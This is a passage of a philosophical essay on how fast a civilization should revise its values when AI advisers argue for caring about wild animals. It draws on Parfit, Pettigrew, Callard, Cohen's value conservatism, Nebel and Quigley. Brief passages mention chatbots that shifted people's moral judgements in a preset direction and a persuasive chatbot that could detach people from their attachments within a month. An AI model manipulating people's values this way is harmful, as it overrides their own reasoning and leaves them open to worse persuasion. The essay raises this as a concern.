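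Counting commitments also treats them all as equally important and equally lasting. Pettigrew reports the philosopher Arif Ahmed's point that many of a person's mental states fade within minutes while others last for years, so a person's connectedness to their future selves falls quickly at first and then levels off. A society is probably similar. Suppose half of its commitments are fashions, which it replaces at 10 per cent a year, and half are deep principles, which it replaces at 0.1 per cent a year. After ten years it has lost a third of its original commitments, far more than the society that replaces 1 per cent a year. After a century it still has about 45 per cent of them, nearly all deep principles. Most people would say that it had stayed more like itself than a society that kept its festivals but gave up its belief in equality before the law, however gradually.

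### The Russian nobleman

In Parfit's main example of a person whose values change, the change is gradual. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

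The nobleman's ideals do fade, and in middle age he asks his wife to revoke the document. Ordinarily, someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it, unless the recipient's judgement is clouded. If a smoker makes you promise not to give him cigarettes, his later begging doesn't release you, because it comes from his addiction. But the nobleman is thinking clearly and has changed his mind. Parfit suggests that the wife may still feel bound, because she made the promise to a young man who in a sense no longer exists, and her middle-aged husband can't speak for him.

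The young man changed gradually over many years, each closely linked to the one before, but his wife still feels that she has lost him. Parfit also quotes a passage in which Proust describes dreading the loss of people he loves, and dreading even more that he will one day be indifferent to it. A citizen who loves the reserves could feel the same about great-grandchildren who don't miss them, and knowing that their indifference would develop gradually would hardly comfort her.

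A civilization could try to imitate the nobleman by handing its reserves to a council sworn to refuse all later requests to interfere with nature. Parfit's discussion of promises suggests that this would be hard to justify. I can promise to help you and all your later selves, but I can plausibly bind only my present self. He allows that it may make sense to think we inherit our parents' commitments. But most of us think our own commitments do not bind our children, and the council would be restraining the founders' descendants.

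The example is also persuasive partly because we admire the young man's ideals. A harsh young landlord might fear that age will make him kind, and make his wife promise never to let him lower the rents. Few people would admire her for holding him to it. If we side with the earlier self only when it has the better values, the fact that it came first matters little.

### Small steps to a place nobody would have leapt to

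Changing by small steps can even make it easier for a civilization to lose what it cares about. Pettigrew's weighting by closeness shows how. He gives no formula for it, so for illustration let *d* be the distance between two sets of values, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and let the future self's weight be

(1 − *d*)/2.

The present self gets the rest. If the future self's values are identical to present ones, each gets half.

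Suppose a civilization faces the same numbers as Aneri, the woman choosing between police work and conservation. Compared with staying as it is, completely changing its values would be worse by 4 for its present self and better by 12 for its new self. The change is worth making only if the new self's weight is more than 4/(4 + 12), or 1/4. But a complete change has a distance of 1, so the new self's weight is (1 − 1)/2, or 0, and the civilization refuses.

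If advisers offer the same change in four steps of 0.25, the people who take each step lose 1 and the people who arrive gain 3, so each step also needs a weight of more than 1/4. The new self now gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/2 = 0.375, so the civilization accepts. After each step, its people measure distance from their new position, so the next step looks equally good to them. After four steps they reach the endpoint they would have refused at the start.

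We can also calculate what the people at the start would think of each stopping point. If the civilization moves a distance *d* in total, they score the result as

12*d* × (1 − *d*)/2 − 4*d* × (1 + *d*)/2 = 4*d* − 8*d*².

| Total distance moved | Score judged from the start | Score of the latest step, judged by those taking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
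| 1 | −4 | 0.5 |

The people at the start would most like to move exactly a quarter of the way and stop, but when they get there, they would most like to move another quarter.

This calculation doesn't include time. Any step shorter than one half passes, so the civilization could make the whole change in three steps of one third, whether over three days or three centuries. A government that approves the whole change in a single vote and phases it in over a hundred years has still taken one large step. People who recommend gradual change often want decisions to be both small and slow, but only their size matters here.

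A civilization that slides in this way hasn't obviously made a mistake, though it will certainly waste resources. It might pay to protect a forest in one decade and pay again to open it up in the next. Pettigrew considers someone who pays a little in the morning to see one musical instead of another, then changes her mind and pays again in the afternoon to switch, ending up with a ticket she could have had for nothing. Many economists would call this irrational, but Pettigrew disagrees, because no single set of preferences would have served both her morning self and her afternoon self better in every choice she might have faced. The same is true of the sliding civilization. The people at the start think it ended up in a terrible place and the people at the end are content, so anyone who calls the slide a mistake needs some other reason for preferring one of their judgements.

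### Fixed limits and comparisons with the start

In the essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar slide. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he could give the money to charity and would still be a pacifist. He would take up to five pills, because he trusts a Gandhi with 95 per cent of his pacifism to stay peaceful. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill cares a little less about pacifism and would be comfortable with 90 per cent. He keeps taking pills until he is rampaging through Delhi.

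The essay's remedy is a *Schelling fence*, an arbitrary line that people commit in advance to defend. Gandhi could give a friend his most treasured possessions, with instructions to destroy them if he ever takes a sixth pill. The civilization in the table could set its fence at 0.25 and get the result its founders like best.

A fence needs strong enforcement, because Gandhi at 95 per cent will want to move it to 90. Its main drawback is that it stops good changes as well as bad ones. If the AI advisers are right about wild animals, a fence a quarter of the way along would leave most of the suffering in place for as long as it held.

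Another remedy is to compare each step with the starting point instead of the previous step. Several versions of this idea appear in the discussion of *Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013). *Mahatma Armstrong* criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they were wiser and more like the people they wish to be. Armstrong worried about someone who wants to be more altruistic, and whose improved versions each care about more things, until they care even about rocks. Yudkowsky replied with a joke in which he shows an AI this sequence as an example of what not to do, and the AI asks him which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. One commenter chose the first step and another chose the last.

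A commenter proposed that the AI should refuse even the first step if the person at the start would object to where it leads. This rule is safe in one way, but the same commenter pointed out that a committed racist would then never accept a version of himself who wasn't racist. Another commenter imagined children who see that adults care more about work and less about play, and set out to solve the "problem of growing up". In the table, the complete change scores −4 when compared with the start, the same as a leap. The civilization avoids the slide by keeping the bias towards its present values that made it refuse the leap.

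One compromise in the same discussion was to allow only two or three steps, which would leave some room for growth. But limiting the number of steps does little without also limiting their size, since three steps that each cover a third of the distance would still take the civilization all the way.

The most promising suggestion was to let a person from before the changes argue with a person from after them, and to accept the final values only if the argument would convince the earlier person. This tests the reasons for the changes instead of how far the values moved. The wilderness civilization might pass, because the advisers argue from beliefs that people already hold. One critic asked how anyone would tell a good argument from hypnosis or clever manipulation, and what to do if the two people had different rules for arguing. Both problems would be serious if the advisers were far better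 at persuading than their listeners were at judging arguments.

None of these remedies requires a civilization to change slowly. Fast change may even make it easier to compare the result with the start. If the four steps take a month, everyone who votes on the last one remembers life before the first, but if they take two centuries, voters can learn only from books and films what their ancestors loved about an untouched forest.

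### Values that people have to learn for themselves

A better argument for going slowly depends on how people acquire values. The philosopher Agnes Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. She believes opera is valuable, but it doesn't matter much to her, and people who know her would be mystified if she went to Germany to hear some. Drawing on Samuel Scheffler, she says that people who value a thing believe it is good, respond to it emotionally, see it as giving them reasons to act, and regard these responses as warranted.

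A citizen could read the advisers' argument and believe the same day that a vole's pain matters. That belief is only one of the four parts. She might still feel no concern for voles when a hard frost is coming, and not know how much effort to put into helping a sick one.

Callard describes several ways people change. In *self-cultivation*, a person changes in order to serve values she already has. Callard gave up vegetarianism when she visited relatives in Hungary, because she valued hospitality and they kept cooking meat for her. In *aspiration*, a person works to acquire a value she understands only vaguely. As a graduate student in classics, Callard translated thousands of pages, composed Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She began to see what was good about classics only by doing this work. People can also change without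 doing the work themselves, as schoolchildren do when teachers shape their interests. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of Callard's book *Aspiration* distinguishes aspiration from taking a drug that reduces a craving for alcohol, because the drug serves a desire the person already has.

In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that people can rationally work for something whose value they can't yet see, because they can act for a provisional kind of reason. Someone learning to appreciate classical music, for example, knows that her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it. Thomason explains in a review of Callard's *Aspiration* that deciding to make such a change is only one part of a longer process and does not complete it. Similarly, a national vote to care about wild animals would not make anybody care about them.

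This gives the civilization a reason to make the change slowly. If it had to finish in a month, most people could only take the advisers' conclusion on trust or let a persuasive chatbot adjust their feelings. Given several years, they could nurse injured animals, argue with their neighbours and find out which of their old attitudes they still endorsed. The same change would do less harm if it took longer, because fewer people would end up living by values they didn't understand.

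One reason it is bad to live by values one doesn't understand is that they are hard to apply to new cases. Vaccinating foxes spares them a painful disease, for example, but more foxes may mean more dead voles. People who care about both animals and know them well can at least begin to weigh these effects, while people who have only memorized a conclusion would have to go back to the advisers each time.

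People may also feel that their own way of life is foreign to them. Pettigrew, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Peter Railton, writes that someone who must give her distant future selves as much weight as her present one will experience the resulting decisions "as an alien set of demands". A whole society could feel this about values it received in a report. Some anti-realists go further and hold that a society constructs its values by arguing about how to live together. On their view, advisers who deliver a finished list have left out the process that would have made the values correct for that society. A moral realist will reject this, but can agree that people lose something when they live under true principles they had no part in working out.

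*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, accepts that the phenomenon she describes is real but finds her theory of it baffling. The review objects that her aspirants have only intellectual respect for what they pursue and no desire for it. The case for going slowly depends only on the phenomenon, which most people who have learned to love a difficult kind of music will recognize. It is also unclear how far the wilderness case involves aspiration. People who already care about stray dogs and believe in treating like cases alike are partly developing values they already have. They can see in advance what the change is for, although their feelings may take years to catch up.

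A society might also make its own decision, after proper debate, to defer to its AI advisers on some moral questions, as patients defer to doctors. But patients usually care about their health already, whereas a citizen who defers on a question about voles may not care about voles at all. By deferring, people can learn what to do long before they value doing it.

Even where the argument succeeds, it supports a delay only about as long as people need to learn the new values. More time adds nothing once they have learned them, so the argument doesn't support a delay of centuries. The time needed differs from person to person, and a warden who has spent twenty years among the animals may need only a few months. People have to start practising early, by opening clinics, running vaccine trials and letting enthusiasts go first, because nobody learns to care for wild animals by leaving them alone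 for forty years.

AI might shorten that time. Callard says that aspirants need mentors, who can help them but can't do the work for them. Her own best teacher would listen intently and often reply only "Another sentence", and Callard would find she had more to say. An AI tutor could perhaps do this for millions of people at once. It would have to draw out each person's own thinking, unlike the chatbots that shifted people's moral judgements in a direction chosen in advance.

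### If identity is not what matters

A critic could say that concern about remaining oneself is misplaced. Parfit holds in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* that personal identity lacks the rational or moral importance people usually give it, although continuity and connectedness can have some of that importance. The same should be true of civilizations, and most people already think of a nation as just its people and the relations between them.

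This objection defeats the simplest version of the argument for going slowly, which is that a fast change would destroy the civilization. If there are only particular links between the civilization's earlier and later stages, and no further fact about whether it survives, then its destruction can't be a reason for delay. A slow change may also preserve no more of those links from beginning to end than a fast one, as in the example of the society that replaces 60 per cent of its commitments.

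Parfit's view also makes it harder to weigh a civilization's integrity against the suffering of animals. He imagines that we can help only one of two nations, and that the one we can help more has had the more fortunate history. Most of us would still help that nation, rather than allow more total suffering just to spread it more evenly between two national histories. Parfit suggests that once we stop thinking of the bearer of a burden as something separate from its parts, we may care less about whose history the burden belongs to. By similar reasoning, a starving vole's pain would matter just as much even if relieving it quickly interrupted a civilization's history.

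The argument from practice is about whether the people alive at a given date understand and endorse the values they live by. It doesn't depend on identity over time, so the objection doesn't defeat it. People can understand and endorse their values even if they have nothing in common with their ancestors, and a thousand years with hardly any change doesn't guarantee that they will.

### If generations replace each other anyway

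Almost everyone alive today will be dead in a century. A woman who has loved the forest for eighty years need never change her values, because her great-grandchildren can grow up with different ones. This seems to make aspiration unnecessary. Callard accepts that young children don't have to understand the values they are acquiring, since parents and teachers know better than they do for a time. Every generation gets its first values this way, and people who grew up caring about wild animals could later examine those values and make them their own, as their grandparents did with the love of wildness.

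The objection is correct that each adult has to change less when a change is spread over generations. That is a reason to go slowly, similar to the reason for letting the reserves' wardens retire instead of dismissing them. But children need teachers, and adults who have only accepted the advisers' conclusion can teach them little more than that conclusion. Some people have to learn the new values in practice before they can raise children with them.

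The time a new value takes to spread through a civilization depends on how many people each person who holds it can teach. Suppose that in a country of six million, a thousand people have learned to care for wild animals, and each person who has learned can teach two others every five years. The number triples every five years and passes six million after forty. If AI tutors allowed each person to teach twenty others in that time, fifteen years would be enough. These numbers are only illustrative, but no supply of tutors could bring the time below the five years that each learner needs.

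## The case for keeping what is already valued

People who have had time to learn the new values may still hesitate to live by them. The untouched forests and the custom of leaving them alone already exist, and both are good. Many people feel that a better replacement is not reason enough to give up something good, just as meeting a slightly kinder stranger is not reason enough to leave a husband.

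The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this feeling late in life. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Philosophers call this view *value conservatism*. It differs from political conservatism, which Cohen continued to oppose. In *Placed*, Switzer (2023) even reads Cohen's essay as an anticapitalist philosophy of valuing.

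Cohen gives three grounds for the bias. He says most about *particular value*. Someone who smashes a fine statue to make way for a slightly finer one treats the old statue as a mere container for beauty. Cohen thinks we should care about the statue as well as its beauty, so we have reason to regret its loss even when a finer one replaces it. *Personal value* comes from a thing's relation to someone. Cohen was attached to a pencil eraser that he didn't think especially valuable. The third ground is *accepting the given*, the idea that people should not try to shape everything to their own aims. Cohen calls the attitude of universal mastery "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane", but he explores this ground only briefly.

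All three apply to the wilderness civilization. Replacing these particular forests with a tended landscape would be a loss even if the new landscape were better. A family has its grandmother's ashes at the edge of one forest. A people who reconsidered every inherited value whenever their AI advisers found an improvement would accept nothing as given.

### A premium on replacement

We can write Cohen's view as a rule. Let *v*(*x*) be the value of an existing thing and *v*(*y*) the value of its possible replacement. Replace *x* with *y* only if

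*v*(*y*) − *v*(*x*) > *c*,

where *c* is a premium for already existing. Someone with no conservative bias sets *c* at zero. If the present way of life is worth 100 and *c* is 20, a new one has to be worth more than 120.

Cohen declined to say how large the premium should be. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Brighouse 2007) quotes him as saying that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients go into the cake than about the proportions. Harry Brighouse objects that the relative weight of different values is also a philosophical question, and that people need the answer when they decide what to do. The philosopher Thomas Hurka replied that philosophers can rule out a cake that is 99 per cent sugar but may be no better than anyone else at judging exact amounts. This gives a civilization little help, since a premium of 5 would permit many changes that a premium of 50 would forbid.

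A fixed premium of any size is a threshold reason, like the fixed disruption in the toy model of how long a change should take. A civilization that gives up its wild forests loses the 20 whether it gives them up over one year or forty.

A premium can even count against moving by stages. Suppose the present way of life is worth 100, a halfway version 115 and the endpoint 130, and that whichever one exists has a premium of 20. Going straight to the endpoint gains 30, which exceeds the premium, but going halfway gains only 15. In a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, Bader (2013) points out that if someone wrongly takes the halfway option, that version then has its own premium, so the remaining gain of 15 is not enough to justify going on. A government that chose the halfway version as a compromise would have reason to stay there permanently, although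 it should have gone all the way at the start.

This is the reverse of Pettigrew's weighting by closeness, which let a civilization reach by small steps an endpoint that it would have refused in one leap. The result here depends on applying the full premium at every stage. If each half of the change destroys only half of what is worth keeping, and so carries a premium of only 10, then both halves pass and splitting the change makes no difference.

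Bader also notices that people would judge the same replacement differently before and after it. Before going halfway, they would be giving up something worth 120, counting the premium, for something worth 115. Afterwards, they would have something worth 135, because the premium would now belong to the new way of life. They should therefore dread the change and then be glad of it, though their gladness would show only that the new way of life exists.

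Cohen also gives little help to a civilization that has already decided to change and is only deciding when. Bader reads Cohen as protecting anything that will exist whatever we choose, including things in the future. If the tended landscape is certain to replace the wild one, both have a premium, and the two premiums cancel out. Bader finds it unclear whether cherishing the old landscape would then mean delaying its end, or whether delay would fail to respect the new one.

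### The reversal test

A critic might say that the premium merely rationalizes a dislike of change. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to choose an option when they are told it is the status quo, even if it is only the colour of a car. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) explains the *reversal test*, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed to detect this bias when it is irrational. If someone opposes both increasing and decreasing something, they apparently think the present amount is best. This would be a surprising coincidence, so they should be able to explain it. If they can't, we have some evidence that they prefer the present amount only because it is the present amount.

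Bostrom and Ord applied the test to people who oppose raising human intelligence but also oppose lowering it. In the wilderness case, we could ask people who refuse to care more about voles whether they want to care less. Most would probably refuse that too, and would then have to explain why the amount of concern they inherited from their ancestors happens to be exactly right.

Nebel lists several explanations that pass the test. Changing may be costly, as it would be for the United States to adopt the metric system. The alternative may be uncertain, or people may have better uses for the effort of working out what to do. The cost of changing and the uncertainty can both be reasons to change slowly. The effort of deciding is a reason to leave the question alone, and going slowly doesn't reduce it.

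Nebel argues that Cohen's view offers another explanation of how people can reasonably oppose both an increase and a decrease without believing that the present amount is ideal. A change in either direction could damage something valuable that exists, such as a way of life or a culture's understanding of itself. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of the change may still outweigh what it destroys.

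Nebel separates this explanation from the disruption of changing by imagining a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right. The genie would reverse the road signs overnight and give drivers vivid memories of having always driven on that side. Many people would say that Parliament would then have no reason to prefer the left. If a genie offered to replace the love of wildness overnight, with no confusion in schools or courts and no grief, anyone who still objected would think that something valuable would disappear. That objection may be good, but it would apply equally to a change that took a hundred years.

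### Where the bias comes from

Cohen's argument about the statue shows that we should care about valuable things, not only about the amount of value in the world, but it is less clear that this gives existing things an advantage over new ones. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines someone who loses a dress that belonged to Princess Diana but acquires another of Diana's dresses that is just as valuable. She may have treasured the first dress for its own sake and still have little to regret. Samuel Scheffler gives the example of a painter who cares about making new pictures but not particularly about preserving old ones. She loves particular paintings rather than an abstract quantity of beauty, yet she has no conservative bias.

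The intuition behind Cohen's cases may also come from historical significance. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) points out that someone who wants to maximize value can count this significance as part of a thing's value. An old college would then be worth more than a new one with equally good teaching, and there would be reason to keep it without any special premium on existing things. O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) likewise finds that Cohen's own cases do not favour his principle over ordinary theories of value, and offers a case that does. It compares two histories of the universe, both without beginning or end. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed until something destroys it at a certain moment. In the second, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. The thing exists for equally long in both,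 but is destroyed only in the first. Anyone who prefers the second for unselfish reasons seems to have a purely conservative intuition.

In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) grants that the case may isolate such an intuition but doubts that it explains much. Cohen thought that every sane person has the conservative disposition to some degree, but a sane person could be indifferent between the two histories. The intuition also has no bearing on speed, because it is about whether a history contains a destruction, and a forest is destroyed whether people clear it over a century or in a year.

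Scheffler explains the bias by what valuing something involves. People who value a friendship or a song think they have reasons to preserve it, and it would be odd to treasure a song and not mind if everybody forgot it. Valuing also involves attachment, which requires acquaintance, and nobody is acquainted with something that doesn't exist yet. People today can therefore value the forests they have walked in, but they can't value a future tended landscape in the same way.

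Nebel objects that Scheffler's view leaves too much unprotected. Nebel doesn't value opera or Slavic literature but thinks it would be wrong to let them disappear when they could easily be saved. People also seem to have reason to preserve a wilderness that no human has ever touched, although on Scheffler's view nobody can be attached to it. The wilderness example fits the reserves fairly well, since most citizens have never gone inside them.

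Nebel instead asks what is good for the thing itself. Some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and if continuing to exist is good for such a thing, we have a reason to preserve it. We have no similar reason to create a possible replacement, because something that never exists is not worse off for that. The principle does not cover a passing pleasure, which is worth having only for the sake of the person who feels it, or the Nazi Party, which is not worth caring about for its own sake.

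Nebel is inclined to think that ecosystems have a good of their own, and that bulldozing one is bad for it. It is less controversial that a vole has a good of its own. If the advisers' plan would spoil the wild ecosystem but save the voles in it from starvation, Nebel's principle gives the civilization reasons for and against the plan and does not settle which are stronger. The principle also gives no general reason to go slowly, since destroying something gradually is still bad for it.

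Quigley returns to attachment but explains it by familiarity. People who deal regularly with a house, a car or a landscape become familiar with it and come to rely on its place in their lives. Losing it hurts, and they usually grieve before they are open to a replacement. This harm counts whether or not the thing was especially valuable, so the same explanation covers Cohen's eraser. People can even become attached through familiarity to something that has never existed. Someone who has spent years designing a dream home would have good reason to prefer it to a slightly better house of a different kind.

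Quigley then asks whether people would do better to train themselves out of forming attachments, if all attachments do is cause pain when they break. Quigley's answer draws on Cohen's idea of accepting the given. Someone who is always looking for a better spouse or home will probably be less happy than someone who is content, even if the search often succeeds, because much of the benefit of contentment comes from not making the comparison.

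AI advisers could make it nearly effortless to compare current values with alternatives. A civilization that received a proposal for better values every month would find it hard to settle into any set of values, even if it rejected most of the proposals. The harm shrinks as proposals become rarer, which is a reason to limit how often people reopen the same question.

### Restoring All Souls

Nebel uses an example to compare these explanations. Suppose that All Souls, the Oxford college where Cohen worked and which he wanted to preserve, admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. Just afterwards, the fellows get a chance to undo everything. Cohen would surely want them to, but his principle protects what exists, which is now the rock label.

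Quigley complains that the example is too easy, because the old college was obviously better. To test a conservative principle, we have to suppose the new All Souls is slightly more valuable than the old one. Many people would still want the old college back soon after losing it. Fifty years later, when the old college's last fellows had died and generations of students had loved the new college, the case for restoring the old one would be much weaker.

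| Ground for the bias | Soon after the change | Fifty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Particular value of what exists (Cohen) | Keep the new college | Keep the new college |
| What is good for the thing (Nebel) | Depends on the worth of each college | Depends on the worth of each college |
| Attachment (Scheffler, as Quigley modifies him) | Restore the old college | Keep the new college |

Only attachment gives an answer that changes in the right way. Cohen acknowledged that his principle favours the newly created thing and considered this a shortcoming. Nebel admits that attachment explains the shift, but worries about what people are attached to once the college is gone. If they are attached to a memory, attachment to an imagined future might be an equally good reason to create something new. Quigley accepts this consequence, which the dream home illustrates, and adds that people usually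 know the past in more detail than anything they imagine.

### Why attachments favour a slower change

Delaying a loss doesn't help people who would grieve over it as much in forty years as they would next spring. A slower change helps them only if their attachments also change in that time.

Suppose a civilization has ten wild valleys, and its advisers want vets and wardens to tend the animals in all of them. People's attachment to the wildness of each valley is worth 10 units. When a valley stops being wild, they suffer 10 units of grief in the first year and half as much each year after that, for a total of 20.

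| How the change happens | Total grief | Worst single year |
|---|---|---|
| All ten valleys in the first year | 200 | 100 |
| No change for ten years, then all ten valleys at once | 200 | 100 |
| One valley a year, with attachments staying equally strong | 200 | 20 |
| One valley a year, with attachments to the remaining wild valleys loosening by a tenth each year | 130 | 15 |

Waiting ten years achieves nothing. Taking one valley a year leaves the total unchanged but makes the worst year far milder, which matters if people cope better with many small losses than with a single huge one. The total falls only in the last row, where people have begun to care less about a valley's wildness before they lose it.

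Quigley's account suggests how this could happen. Attachments grow through regular contact, so a family that starts visiting the first tended valley may become fond of the healthy hares there while nine wild valleys remain. By the time the last valley changes, the family has something else to love. After a sudden change, the wild valleys would be gone and hardly anybody would be attached to the tended ones yet, so most people would want to reverse the change just after they had suffered the full loss.

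Unlike a fixed premium on existing values, people's attachment to them is a reason to revise slowly. It also limits how long a delay is justified. If attachments weaken by a tenth each year, only about 12 per cent of their original strength is left after twenty years, and waiting another twenty would spare people little further loss. The argument favours starting early, because attachments don't begin to weaken until people have some contact with the new way of life.

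Quigley's justification gives us a reason to object to using AI to speed up the loosening. A persuasive chatbot might talk people out of loving the wild valleys in a month. If grief were all that mattered, this would be as good as twenty years of Sunday walks in a tended valley, and faster. But it is good for people to accept much of what they have without constantly looking for something better, and people whom a machine could detach from anything in a month would have lost that acceptance. They would also have no protection against the next chatbot, which might recommend something worse.

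### Do these arguments protect values?

So far the arguments have been about forests, statues and colleges, but the advisers want to change people's values. A reason to keep the forests is not by itself a reason to keep treasuring them. The civilization could stop treasuring wildness and still leave every forest standing, perhaps because tending the animals turned out to be impossible. It could also go on treasuring wildness after a fire had destroyed the forests.

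A premium also has less influence when values are in dispute. Suppose *c* is a fifth of the existing thing's value, the size Quigley uses to illustrate a moderate bias. By the civilization's present values, wild valleys are worth 100 and tended ones 90, so it would keep the wild valleys even without a premium. By the advisers' values, wild valleys are worth 40 and tended ones 150, so tending them gains 110, while the premium for keeping them wild is only 8. The premium changes the decision only when the two options are close in value, and people with different values will rarely agree that they are.

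Some philosophers include values among the things worth keeping. Nebel's 2015 paper suggests that we may have some reason to accept our values as given, along with our families and natures, but warns that this disposition can become excessive. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, includes moral precepts in what we inherit from earlier generations, and recommends appreciating what is good in this inheritance before trying to improve it.

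Smyth (2024) argues that McPherson wavers between two incompatible attitudes, affirming the world as it is and affirming only the parts of it that are actually valuable. Both attitudes are a problem for someone who wants to protect inherited values. The first would require a society that has inherited slavery to affirm it. The second would require people to find out which of their values are good, which the AI advisers claim to have done already.

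Practices and languages better connect the case for keeping things to the case for keeping values. Nebel's 2015 paper uses "things" in a wide sense that includes practices and traditions, and a practice consists partly of what its participants care about. Mourners who scatter ashes at the edge of a reserve are returning someone to a place that nobody manages. If they came to see the forest mainly as a place where animals starve, they could scatter the ashes in the same way, but it would be a different farewell. A language might also have a word for the respect that people show an animal by leaving it alone. Speakers who no longer felt that respect would understand the word only as historians do. Anyone who has reason to preserve the farewell or the language therefore has some reason to preserve the love of wildness.

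A reason to keep a practice can protect the values behind it, but only indirectly, and the protection can't be stronger than the case for the practice. It is also unreliable, because when a practice can continue under different values, a reason to keep it is not a reason to keep the original values. Many people enjoy religious festivals long after they have stopped believing in the religion, and mourners might find a new meaning in an old rite.

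Some practices also change by their nature. Nebel (2021) observes that nobody has reason to preserve a sandcastle or a chalk drawing forever, and that cutting a conversation short can be bad for it, although dragging it out past its proper end does it no good. A society's moral tradition resembles a long conversation. If the advisers announced the answer to a question about wild animals while citizens were still halfway through arguing about it, and the government acted on that answer, something of value would have ended too early. This is a modest reason to go more slowly, and it lasts until people have finished the argument.

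Attachment gives a more direct reason to keep existing values than any of this. The civilization considers its restraint towards nature one of its best qualities, and people who have built their self-respect on it will be hurt to lose it, much as they would be to lose a home. On Quigley's account, this hurt matters even if the quality was never especially valuable. So attachment, the explanation that extends most easily from things to values, is also the one that favours slower change.

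Quigley does not go so far as to say that people should cherish their own conservatism. If the disposition to keep things stopped doing them good, they would have no reason to keep it.

### What injustice takes out of protection

Cohen limited his conservatism to matters other than justice. He wanted to preserve things that have intrinsic value, and an unjust arrangement has none. He rejected political conservatism because he thought it conserved injustice. His view therefore gives a slave-owning society no reason to keep slavery, however old the institution is or however fond of it the owners are.

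The premium on existing values does not protect values that wrong people, so it does not count against many of the revisions that people now admire most, including the ones that ended slavery. It still covers reverence for ancestors, styles of hospitality, a taste for solitude and other values that wrong nobody. Most real practices contain some elements that wrong people and some that do not, and a society can give up the first while keeping the second. For example, a society that abolishes slavery can keep the songs that slaves composed and the houses they built.

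It is hard to say whether Cohen's premium covers the love of wildness. By the civilization's present values, leaving a vole to starve is unfortunate but not unjust, because nobody has done anything to the vole. The advisers might reply that people who could help and don't are wronging it. People hoped the premium would help them decide whether the advisers are right, but they would have to decide that first to know whether the premium applies.

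Cohen's own theory of justice widens the exclusion further. He was a *luck egalitarian*, who held that inequalities are unjust when they result from brute luck instead of people's choices. McPherson argues that this conflicts with Cohen's conservatism, because the talents and circumstances people are born with are part of the given too. If justice also required us to correct for bad luck among animals, a vole born into a hard winter would have a claim to help, and conservatism would no longer protect the custom of leaving it alone. McPherson prefers a theory of economic justice on which everybody should have enough. If that standard applied to animals, a starving vole would still have a claim to help, because it doesn't have enough.

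Bader raises a different difficulty about bad things. If existing good things get a bonus, perhaps existing bad things should get a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 5. An existing evil of −10 then counts as −15, so replacing it with an evil of −13 would seem an improvement. Once it exists, the new evil counts as −18, and an evil of −16 looks better. People could make things steadily worse while believing that every step was an improvement. Giving bad things neither a bonus nor a penalty avoids this, but Bader thinks Cohen still needs to explain why good and bad things should be treated so differently.

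Attachments to unjust things are real as well. Quigley gives the example of people who grew up in suburbs and came to love them before anyone could have known that suburban housing would be bad for the climate and for a fair distribution of wealth. If justice now requires a change, losing their way of life will hurt these residents even though they have done nothing wrong. Someone who loves the untouched forests is in the same position if the advisers are right.

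This hurt is still a reason to change more slowly, but the victims of an injustice suffer for as long as it lasts, often far more than the people who have to give it up. A civilization can sometimes ease those people's grief without prolonging the injustice. For example, it could tend the animals at once and still keep the paths, the songs and the place where families scatter ashes.

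## How moral reflection can go wrong, and what waiting can teach

Even if the AI advisers were right about wild animals, attachment, grief and the time people need to learn new values would be reasons for care. But the advisers may be wrong. The best philosophers looked for a flaw in their argument and found none, but there may be one too subtle for them to find. A civilization that waits might discover the mistake before doing much harm. Whether that justifies a delay depends on the kind of mistake and how people could find it.

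### The order in which people meet arguments

Two sisters thinking through the same question could read all the same material, make no errors of logic, and still disagree because they read it in a different order. One starts with a veterinary report on parasites, and when she reads the poets of the reserves years later, she finds their poems beautiful and a little heartless. The other reads the poets first, and then finds the report accurate but beside the point.

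A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* sees a problem with any plan that begins with learning a lot of facts: "everything you learn changes you, and frames everything you learn later". The commenter doubts that perfect memory and enormous intelligence would remove this effect.

This is awkward for anti-realists who define better values as the ones people would hold after ideal reflection. If several good ways of reflecting lead to different values, the definition doesn't pick out one set. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who finds the definition attractive, has looked for a way to identify the right procedure. Using the procedure people prefer now leaves that preference unexamined, and using the one they would prefer after reflecting requires already knowing how they should reflect. Nor is it enough that people endorse a procedure after going through it, since successful brainwashing would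 pass that test. Carlsmith concludes that people have to decide some of what they value, and can't leave all of it for a better-informed version of themselves to discover. He allows that the versions of a person produced by different procedures might still agree about a great deal.

Another exchange under Dai's essay shows how much depends on metaethics. One commenter compares reflection to finding the prime factors of a huge number. Someone could search for a century using the best method she knows and still miss a factor that a stranger could show her in a second. Another commenter replies that a number's factors don't depend on the method used to find them, whereas on the anti-realist view there is no right answer for reflection to find apart from the one it produces. A realist can accept the comparison and will say that at least one of the sisters is mistaken.

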